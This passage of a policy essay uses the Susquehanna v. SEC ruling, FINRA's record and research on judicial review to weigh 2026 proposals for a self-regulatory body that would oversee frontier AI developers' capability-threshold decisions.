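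Five of the twelve options exchanges owned OCC in equal shares. Under OCC's plan, they would contribute capital and make the emergency promise, and OCC would pay them dividends from its fees. OCC had always refunded its surplus fees to clearing members, the firms that settle trades for their customers, but under the plan about half of the surplus would go to the five owners. Two exchanges with no stake in OCC objected, as did a clearing member and the trading firm Susquehanna. They argued that the dividends were a windfall that would put the owners' competitors at a disadvantage. The SEC approved the plan in February 2016, and the objectors sued.

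The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017) depended largely on whether OCC's dividends were a fair return on its owners' money. The SEC said that OCC's board, "with the assistance of independent outside financial experts," had determined that they were. Chief Judge Merrick Garland asked who these experts were, how the SEC knew they were independent, and what analysis they had done. He concluded that the SEC "took OCC's word for it." The agency did not appear to have identified the experts or seen their work, and its lawyer stopped relying on them at oral argument.

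The SEC also argued that it could trust OCC's process, because directors representing the owners had negotiated with directors representing clearing members, and a supermajority had approved the result. But the owners could veto some proposals, and only four of the nine directors representing clearing members had voted for the plan. The exchanges without shares had no directors, and the owners were on both sides of the deal over dividends. Garland observed that the process the SEC relied on was little more than OCC's ordinary way of governing itself, so the same argument would justify nearly any plan OCC proposed.

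The SEC's remaining defense was that OCC's formula would keep dividends reasonable, but the SEC had not explained why the formula itself, which gave the owners about half of the surplus, was reasonable.

Garland found the same problem in four other parts of the order. The SEC had accepted the capital target because OCC "represents that it used various measures." It had praised the plan for lowering OCC's fees at the start of the year but ignored the smaller refunds at the end. It excused this by citing OCC's statement that a "possibly" significant portion of refunds never reached customers. It had also misread the plan, thinking that a prolonged emergency would permanently end both refunds and dividends, when dividends could resume. Finally, it had accepted OCC's assurance that OCC had followed its own bylaws.

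The court held that Congress had required the SEC to make its own finding, so the SEC had to review OCC's analysis critically or do its own. It did not decide whether the dividends were too high. Under the ruling, an agency may still use a private body's analysis after examining it. The SEC later described its 2016 review as *de novo*, so even the most demanding standard of review does not guarantee that the reviewing agency has read the evidence.

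The court left the plan in force under *Allied-Signal* because the SEC might be able to justify it and the objectors themselves had called unwinding it a "logistical nightmare." OCC and the SEC had assured the judges that they could unwind it later. Courts uphold SEC approvals when the SEC has done the necessary analysis. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) notes, for example, that the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's approval of technology that the stock exchange IEX uses to protect its customers from faster traders.

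### What happened after the remand

OCC now had to supply material that the SEC had never requested. Between October 2017 and October 2018, OCC and its opponents sent the SEC a series of arguments and expert reports. OCC asked the SEC to keep its internal documents from the public but let its opponents read them under a confidentiality agreement. Critics of an AI developer could read its record on similar terms.

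OCC's expert estimated that the dividends the owners expected when they agreed to invest $150 million were worth between $128.6 million and $137.8 million, which would mean they were not overpaid. SEC (2019) found several faults in this estimate. The expert had taken the expected dividends from a report by the bank Barclays without explaining its assumptions, and OCC had since paid more than Barclays predicted. OCC announced dividends of about $17 million for 2015, $25.6 million for 2016 and $32.5 million for 2017, which add up to half of the owners' investment in three years. The SEC also could not reproduce the expert's figure of 14 percent for OCC's cost of equity, the return its shareholders would require. But it rejected the estimate by the opponents' expert too, who had put a fair return close to 5 percent by comparing OCC's shares with safer investments such as debt.

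On February 13, 2019, the SEC disapproved the plan because OCC, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the plan avoided an unnecessary burden on competition. The SEC did not find that the plan was harmful.

The SEC's second reason concerned OCC's bylaws, which required it to promptly tell exchanges without shares about any information that its executive chairman considered "of competitive significance" to them. OCC had told them nothing about the plan. It argued that the duty applied only if the chairman decided that something was significant, and that he had never done so. The SEC replied that the protection would be "illusory" if he could avoid it by not considering the question, and it could not tell from the evidence whether he had considered it.

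The record rule would have barred a court from using the later dividends to judge the 2016 approval, but the SEC could use them because it was making a new decision. The SEC reached the opposite result from its first decision, whereas in *Chenery* it reached the same result with better reasons.

OCC returned $110 million of the $150 million and planned to build up its capital from income it would otherwise have paid out, according to FIA's *OCC returns $110 million to exchanges after SEC rejects capital plan* (2019). In January 2020 the SEC approved a replacement plan, described in its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Options Clearing Corporation; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2020). Under that plan, if fees fail to restore OCC's capital, OCC must use part of its executives' deferred pay and then, if necessary, charge its clearing members a special fee.

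The objectors won, but the original plan had operated for almost four years. That delay did limited damage because OCC could return the money.

### The proposals of 2026

Thomas's April article started from the problem that a developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers, while antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on common limits. If Congress required every frontier developer to join one self-regulatory organization, all of them would bear the same burden, and the law could exempt their cooperation from antitrust claims. Google published a similar plan in June.

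The proposal that attracted most attention came on July 14 from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he predicted that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities was "probably only a few short years away." According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants an industry-funded standards body that has a majority of independent directors and answers to the US government. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust," all frontier models, including foreign models and those with published weights, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.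 Hassabis told Axios he hoped it would be operating before the end of the year.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body under SEC supervision, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites that report and lists the idea's supporters. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

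The chief executives still disagree about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release from its first day, while Sam Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States.

Bessent's plan was still under review on July 30, when Thomas (2026) published a more detailed design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Congress has not created an AI SRO, and the SEC could not simply register one under existing law, because the U.S. Code section that covers bodies like FINRA, *Registered securities associations*, provides for associations "of brokers and dealers." Developers could start Hassabis's voluntary stage without a statute, but any of them could decline to join.

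In April, Thomas proposed a new supervising agency and a board seat for each company. In the July version, the supervisor would develop out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to test for cyber and biological threats. Companies would jointly elect a minority of the board, so that no single firm could easily steer the rules. New independent directors would need support from both the industry directors and the current independent directors, and only the board could remove them. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO.

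The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also ask the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas wants the statute to require reasons for these actions and allow courts to review them.

### Where a threshold decision would enter

In Thomas's example, a developer's model scores above a set level on the SRO's biology test. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the developer.

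AI developers now define their own capability thresholds. Under SEC-style supervision, an SRO would propose the threshold, say 60 points out of 100, and the supervisor would have to approve it. After *Susquehanna*, the supervisor could not rely only on a vote of the SRO's board or the reputation of its experts. It would have to examine why the SRO chose 60 and whether a model scoring 55 could still help an attacker. If it did not, a court could send the rule back.

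The company would still make a threshold decision under that rule. If it reported a score of 57 and concluded that the model was below the threshold, the SRO's examiners would ask how hard its testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether other evidence, such as a trial with volunteers, suggested more danger. The questions from *State Farm* would be most useful here. But Thomas does not specify how far the examiners should defer to a developer's reading of ambiguous results. FINRA faces this problem less often because it usually asks whether a broker has already done something wrong, such as taking a customer's money, while an AI examiner would have to judge a prediction about what strangers might do with a model.

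If the examiners disagreed with the company, the dispute would go to settlement and, if that failed, to formal adjudication. The company could then appeal to the SRO's board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. The court would review the supervisor's reasons, with the company's own reasons as part of the evidence. Flaws in the company's reasons would do it little harm if the supervisor had good grounds for agreeing with them.

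If the examiners agreed with the company, probably nobody would appeal. The Exchange Act requires an SRO to notify the SEC of penalties, refusals of membership and limits on access to its services, but not of decisions not to act. An AI statute copied from it would require the SRO to tell the supervisor about every model it blocked but none that it cleared. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model would usually do more harm than wrongly blocking a safe one.

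Congress could borrow another part of the Exchange Act to fix this. Some rule changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SRO could file each clearance with its reasons, and the supervisor could suspend it during a short period before release. The SRO would also have to say which evidence it had examined itself. If a developer claimed that independent biologists had found the risk low, and the SRO passed this on without learning who they were, the clearance would have the same defect as the SEC's approval of the dividends.

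### FINRA's record

Critics of the idea point to FINRA. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the firms that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can label high-risk firms "restricted," but it labeled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has an interest in finding fault, but Bennett's criticism is harder to discount.

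Thomas replies that capture threatens every kind of regulation, and that SROs have improved in response to past scandals. After a 1994 scandal over how dealers quoted stock prices, the SEC required more diverse boards that included public members. FINRA's board now has 12 public directors and 10 from the industry. Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals.

That incentive would probably help with enforcement but not with setting the rules. A developer benefits when the SRO catches a competitor cheating, but all developers benefit from a threshold that is too lenient. In *Susquehanna*, the SEC accepted OCC's account until exchanges outside the ownership group, which stood to lose money, took the SEC to court. A lenient biology threshold would injure no competitor, and people who merely feared an attack could seldom sue. A supervisor might therefore repeat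 the SEC's mistake for years without anyone able to challenge it. Congress could reduce this danger by creating a public advocate with a right to see the record and raise objections with the supervisor, although the courts might still refuse to hear the advocate's appeal.

### A dozen members and no settled tests

Thomas estimates that an AI SRO might have about a dozen members. Each would have far more political influence than an ordinary broker. Thomas proposes a strong independent board and protection for whistleblowers, and argues that a supervisor can watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands. That is probably true of their conduct, but it does not help much with the choice of rules, because a few firms can reach a common position more easily than 3,000 can.

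The lack of settled tests is a bigger problem. When the SEC reviews an SRO's rule, it compares the rule with requirements set by Congress, such as protecting investors and avoiding unnecessary burdens on competition. An AI statute that only told the supervisor to approve "safe" rules would give the supervisor and the courts little to compare those rules with. Hassabis would make the tests mandatory only after they had been shown to work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but told Kahn's readers, in effect, that a voluntary stage needs a clear route to a mandatory one. Without a date for that change or a definition of "effective and robust," companies could remain in the voluntary stage indefinitely.

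Weak tests also make the burden of proof more important. In 2019 the SEC found both expert reports on OCC's dividends unconvincing, and OCC lost because it had the burden. Evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold is often just as inconclusive. The SRO might block almost every advanced model if developers had to prove that their models were below the threshold, and almost none if examiners had to prove that they were above it. The SRO could compromise by requiring the developer to prove only that its safeguards would be sufficient if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Opus 4, and it would let a company release a useful model without settling exactly how dangerous it was.

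### How much power can a private body have?

The Constitution limits the power that Congress can give to private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix hours and wages for everyone else. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve or change them. Courts developed the private nondelegation doctrine from these cases. Under this doctrine, a private body may help an agency but must remain subordinate to it.

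In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a program that requires telephone companies to pay into a fund subsidizing phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund will need each quarter, and its estimates take effect if the FCC does not act within 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company only advised the FCC, which kept the final decision. That reasoning lends some support to an AI SRO whose rules need a supervisor's approval.

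Enforcement by a private regulator carries more legal risk. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA wanted to expel a brokerage through a fast procedure in which the expulsion would take effect before SEC review. The D.C. Circuit ruled that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, because the firm could be out of business before the government had considered its case. The court let the hearing continue but barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the hearing as well.

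Courts have disagreed about whether a similar body for horse racing is constitutional. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's rulemaking power in 2022 because the FTC could only check the rules against the statute, not change them. Congress then gave the FTC power to modify the rules. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that change but held that the authority had too much control over enforcement, while two other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

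Thomas's July design takes account of these disputes by letting the supervisor write rules and enforce them directly against developers, so the SRO would never have exclusive control of rulemaking or enforcement. The April proposal to let the SRO suspend a model on its own authority is more vulnerable to legal challenge. A court might tolerate a short suspension of one model, since the developer could keep selling others, but an order that stopped a company from operating would closely resemble the expulsion in *Alpine*. It would be safer for the SRO to refer urgent cases to the supervisor, which could issue the order and state its reasons. Requiring clearance before release would cause less difficulty, because a company appealing a denial would not have lost a product it was already selling.

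According to Thomas, the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so any supervisor will be subject to political control. Thomas hopes that the SRO's board, which the president cannot remove, will provide the independence that agencies have lost. But the doctrine requires that the supervisor be able to overrule the board, so a White House hostile to a developer could press the supervisor to reject a clearance. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor can edit rules and require it to justify its actions in court. Reasoned decision-making would then protect developers from the supervisor, in addition to protecting the public from developers.

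In the private delegation cases, courts mainly ask whether an agency has the power to overrule a private body. *Susquehanna* also requires the agency to examine what the private body tells it, which takes specialists. Thomas says good AI engineers earn about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay, and proposes that the industry-funded SRO hire them. The supervising agency would still need some specialists of its own to judge the SRO's work. CAISI, which Thomas proposes as the supervisor, lost its director in July after about three months, and Kahn reports a belief that it had lost influence within the administration.

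## Does requiring reasons lead to better decisions or only longer documents?

An AI supervisor would need costly specialists to read developers' reasons, and developers would need staff to write them. That effort is worthwhile if people make better decisions when they have to explain them. Scholars have studied how court review affects federal agencies for decades, but they can seldom tell whether a particular decision was good. So they have mostly measured other things, such as how often agencies changed course after losing in court, how judges voted and how long rules took to issue.

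### What agencies did after losing

Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, tested administrative lawyers' usual assumption that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. Using federal appeals court decisions from 1965 to 1985, they followed remanded cases back to the agencies and found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40 percent of them. So a remand is often more than the "hopeless formality" that Justice Jackson feared in the second *Chenery* case.

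But a major change is not always an improvement. The challenger may be a company that escaped a sensible limit, or the agency may have given up because a new president wanted something else. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a 2000 study by William Jordan of 71 cases in which courts sent rules back. Jordan concluded that review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals." Both findings can be true because an agency can make a large concession and still keep most of its policy.

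The clearest evidence that remands can produce mostly paperwork comes from veterans' disability benefits. In 1988 Congress created a court to review the Board of Veterans' Appeals and required the Board to give written "reasons or bases" for its decisions. *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) found that the court faulted the Board's explanation in four-fifths of its remands. In fiscal year 2016, nearly half of all recorded reasons for remand were that the Board had discussed something, but not thoroughly enough for the court.

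Ridgway tracked 225 issues that the court sent back in early 2011. When they returned, the Board granted benefits on 15 percent (close to its usual rate), denied 9 percent again, and sent the other 76 percent to local offices to collect more evidence. In the end, only 32 issues (14 percent) led to benefits on the evidence the Board had when it first denied them. Another 60 succeeded because of new evidence, so many veterans gained mainly because the remand kept their files open.

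The Board's overall grant rate stayed between 12 and 15 percent from 2005 to 2016, while cases took longer. From 2009 to 2016, the share of issues it denied fell from 45 to 24 percent, and the share it remanded to local offices rose from 37 to 54 percent. Most of the remanded cases came back to the Board.

The Board's accuracy may have changed even though its grant rate stayed flat, since the mix of cases may have changed too. One wrongful denial in seven is also a serious error rate for the veterans concerned. But Ridgway and Ames argue that the court could have corrected many such errors itself by reviewing the Board's findings of fact instead of asking for more explanation. The court also gave the Board little guidance on how much explanation was enough. In 2016 one judge affirmed the Board on 20 percent of issues and another on 52 percent.

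An AI reviewer could repeat this mistake by returning a file with a general request to say more. Requiring the reviewer to name the gap and explain how filling it might change the decision would give the company something specific to investigate.

### How much depends on the judge

*The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) examined whether judges' votes on arbitrariness followed their politics, using 653 appeals court cases from 1996 to 2006. The cases involved the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. Miles and Sunstein generally classed an agency decision as liberal if a company had challenged it, and as conservative if a union or public interest group had. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2009) reported how often judges voted to uphold each kind.

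| | Liberal decisions | Conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges appointed by Democrats | 72% | 55% |
| Judges appointed by Republicans | 58% | 72% |

Appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges. Panels of three Democratic appointees upheld liberal agency decisions 43 percentage points more often than conservative ones, while panels of three Republican appointees upheld them 29 points less often. Courts assign judges at random, so the same agency decision could be upheld or struck down depending on which judges heard the case. Miles and Sunstein suggested that courts should perhaps soften hard-look review.

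Strauss (2008), in *Overseers or "The Deciders"*, objected that NLRB cases outnumbered EPA cases in this data by twelve to one, leaving only about 50 environmental cases. The labor cases mostly concern events in a particular workplace, and judges rarely apply *State Farm* to them. Strauss accepted that politics influences judges but thought the study showed little about hard-look review of science. This is a good objection to the numbers, but it leaves no reliable count for the scientific cases.

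The politics of the appointing president mattered much less on mixed panels. Sunstein and Miles suggest that a judge with a different outlook may point out when colleagues are straying from the legal standard. A statute on reviewing AI developers could therefore require each panel to include, for example, someone who has worked in the industry and someone who has criticized it.

The choice of legal standard may matter less than lawyers think. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published cases, reports no consistent association between the rules on deference and agencies' success in court. The trend in success rates did not change substantially when the *Chevron* era began. Success rates could stay steady even if the rules matter, because agencies may take more legal risks when courts become lenient, and challengers may drop their weaker cases. The study also concerns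 deference in general, while *Chevron* was about interpreting statutes. Still, anyone drafting a law on AI review should probably spend as much effort on choosing the reviewers as on wording the standard.

### The ossification debate

Many administrative lawyers believe that review has made rulemaking slow and rigid, or "ossified." In an influential 1992 article, Thomas McGarity argued that since the mid-1970s the courts, the White House and Congress had each added demands, until agencies struggled to finish important rules and turned to informal guidance or case-by-case regulation instead. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst similarly argued that NHTSA, the agency in *State Farm*, had turned from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars. Some scholars have used this argument to call for abolishing court review of rules.

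In a recent example from Caputo, the EPA took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and the introduction to the rule ran to 200 pages, although the APA requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose.

Such examples can't show how common the problem is. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) studied every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. It concluded that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly, and that required procedures might even speed rules up, though this effect could fade or reverse for proposals pending a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) notes that these findings contradict the prevailing view among administrative law scholars.

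That study began after ossification had supposedly set in, so it had no earlier period for comparison. To get one, Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every proposal for public comment that the Department of the Interior published from 1950 to 1990. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, and compared the years before and after 1976. The department usually proposed 40 to 70 rules a year around 1960. It proposed more than 100 a year from 1976 to 1978, when hard-look review may have been at its most severe, and 136 in 1988. Yackee and Yackee called the evidence for ossification "mixed at best."

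A change in Interior's policy on public comment explains part of this growth. The department believed that the law exempted most of its work from public comment, and it did not agree to seek comments whenever feasible until 1958. Trends also differed within the department. The Fish and Wildlife Service went from 15 or 20 proposals a year in the 1960s to more than 50 in the 1980s, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs proposed fewer.

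Counting rules also gives a minor hunting regulation the same weight as a national air standard. An agency could publish hundreds of small rules and still abandon the few that would certainly bring a lawsuit, which is what McGarity feared most. And if staff did most of their defensive work before publishing a proposal, the time from proposal to final rule would not include that work.

The law professor Richard Pierce defends the ossification thesis in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. He suggests asking experts in the agencies' work how long is too long for a rulemaking, and says "a veritable army" of them consider ossification a source of serious problems. Their experience is evidence, particularly about major rules, but Yackee and Yackee were testing this same belief. The safest conclusion is that review has not stopped agencies from making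 rules in general, but may have delayed or deterred some of the most important ones.

Requiring reasons also delays deregulation. Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* describes how a federal court in California struck down the Trump administration's attempt to reverse limits on methane from oil and gas production. The Interior Department had ignored, among other things, its duty to assess the effect on small businesses. *State Farm* also protected a safety rule from a hasty repeal. For AI, a duty to give reasons would slow a company that wanted to remove safeguards as well as one that wanted to release a model.

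### Careful work and defensive writing

The best argument that review improves decisions comes from inside an agency. William Pedersen, an EPA official whom Strauss quotes, wrote in 1975 that senior officials rarely understood a rule's technical details. If they were the only reviewers, staff had little reason to consider outsiders' objections in detail. But a court would "inquire into the minute details of methodology, data sufficiency and test procedure." Pedersen thought this gave employees who cared about careful work "a lever with which to move those who do not." Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who wanted another month of testing could tell executives that a reviewer would ask for it.

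Expecting review can also lead staff to write about everything. Suppose a decision faces twenty minor objections, and each one, if left undiscussed, has an independent 5 percent chance of leading a reviewer to send the decision back. A team that ignored all twenty would face a 64 percent chance of having the decision sent back (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). It would therefore discuss them all, although each is probably trivial, and nobody involved would gain by cutting the document. The important doubts would then be harder to find.

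In a 1999 review of psychology experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they must justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this after committing to a position tend to look for ways to defend it. This supports the *Chenery* principle's requirement that reasons be given at the time of the decision. It also supports Strauss's point that agency staff can't adapt their science to a judge's tastes, because they don't know which judges they will get. A developer that chooses its own reviewer knows who will review it, so it would have less reason to examine its own arguments.

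### Months of review and weeks between models

Court review is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, which is fairly quick for a federal appeal. Anthropic published findings on Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If someone had challenged the June finding on the day of release, a ruling 200 days later would have come in late December, after two newer models had replaced Mythos 5.

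Private reviewers have been faster, but METR still published its review of the Opus 4.6 finding three months after the release, and its assessment of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks. Mark and Scher similarly warn that regulators' procedures may prove too burdensome for a field that moves this quickly.

A late review can still be useful if the company relies on the same argument again. METR's objection to the survey of Anthropic's staff would apply to any later survey with the same choice of answers. Pedersen likewise valued court decisions partly as precedents for whoever wrote the next rule. But a late review is less useful if the company has since changed its method or threshold, as Anthropic did twice in 2026. Reviewers could avoid some of the delay by examining a company's test methods and threshold definitions before any model depends on them, leaving only the new results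 and the final judgment to check at release.

### Could a generalist judge follow the evidence?

A judge without technical training could have spotted some of the flaws in the Opus 4.6 finding, such as the vague answers in the staff survey. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's research speed would be much harder to assess, because the judge would need to know which assumption about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was realistic.

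Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed about whether judges should evaluate technical evidence themselves. Judges who can't follow the evidence may defer to the agency. Caputo reports that Justice John Paul Stevens said during the deliberations over *Chevron*, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." If reviewers of AI developers also deferred when confused, a company could benefit from presenting its evidence unclearly. A technical adviser who answered only to the court would reduce this advantage, as would a rule that the company loses if it can't make its reasoning clear.

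### Tests that nobody runs

Developers make many decisions that outsiders might never review, such as holding a model back, using it only inside the company, or skipping a test. If the law required reasons only for a public release, these other choices would become easier by comparison.

Some bias toward caution could help, because a company suffers only part of the harm from a catastrophe its model causes. But a company that kept a model in-house to avoid writing reasons for releasing it would forgo the benefits of release and still face the risks of internal use. Requiring the company to record its decision to give staff access would remove much of the incentive to do this.

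Skipped tests are a bigger worry. Suppose a test has a one-in-four chance of producing an alarming result, which would take six weeks to investigate and explain. Running the test then delays the release by an average of 1.5 weeks (0.25 × 6). Skipping it causes a delay only if the reviewer objects. If an objection would delay the release by eight weeks, the company can expect to save time by skipping the test when it thinks the chance of an objection is below about 19 percent (1.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.19). A reviewer who looked only at the evidence in the file might never notice that the test was missing.

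A 1976 law required companies to notify the EPA before manufacturing a new chemical but did not require them to test it first. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests, but it first needed evidence that the chemical might be risky or that people would be widely exposed to it. Congress strengthened the law in 2016.

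Ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review would only partly solve the problem, because agencies generally don't have to commission their own studies. A stricter rule for AI developers could list the required tests in advance and treat any missing test as a defect in the decision, whatever reasons the company gave.

### Deference to audit

Caputo proposes rewarding tests directly, through a standard he calls "deference to audit," for agencies that use AI systems in their decisions. Employing experts would no longer earn an agency deference in court. Instead, the agency would have to keep Caputo's Model and System Dossier, monitor the system in use, and have an independent auditor verify that it had met set standards. The court would then presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had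 missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

The idea could be adapted to threshold decisions. A developer would run a required set of danger tests, and an auditor would check whether the developer's testers had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. If they had, the reviewer would accept the results and focus on whether the developer's conclusion followed from them.

This would fix several of the problems above. Unlike the veterans' board, staff would know what earns deference, so they would have less reason to address every conceivable objection. A company that skipped a required test would lose the presumption in its favor. Judges would not have to evaluate the experiments themselves. Caputo also expects agencies to reuse an audit across many decisions. An audited test method could likewise be used for several models, which would save time at each release.

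Caputo's main argument against relying on explanations is that they show only that an agency "can tell a good story" about its AI system. The criticism is fair when nobody knows why the system gave a particular answer. But people make threshold decisions, and their explanations can reveal bad reasoning, as METR found when it examined Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6. Audits would therefore work better alongside a duty to give reasons than in place of one.

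The proposal also depends on good tests. Even if an auditor had certified that Anthropic ran every automated test of Opus 4.6 correctly, the decision would still have depended on the staff survey. If the standards accepted such a survey, Anthropic would have received deference on its weakest evidence. Deference should therefore lapse when the developer or the auditor reports that a test can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

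Somebody also has to choose the auditors and write their standards. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies with outside government auditors and central review of the most consequential systems. He concedes that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they check. If developers hired the auditors instead, auditing could fail the way credit ratings did before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, while the companies that issued those securities paid the rating agencies. Many of the top ratings proved badly wrong, and in 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings.
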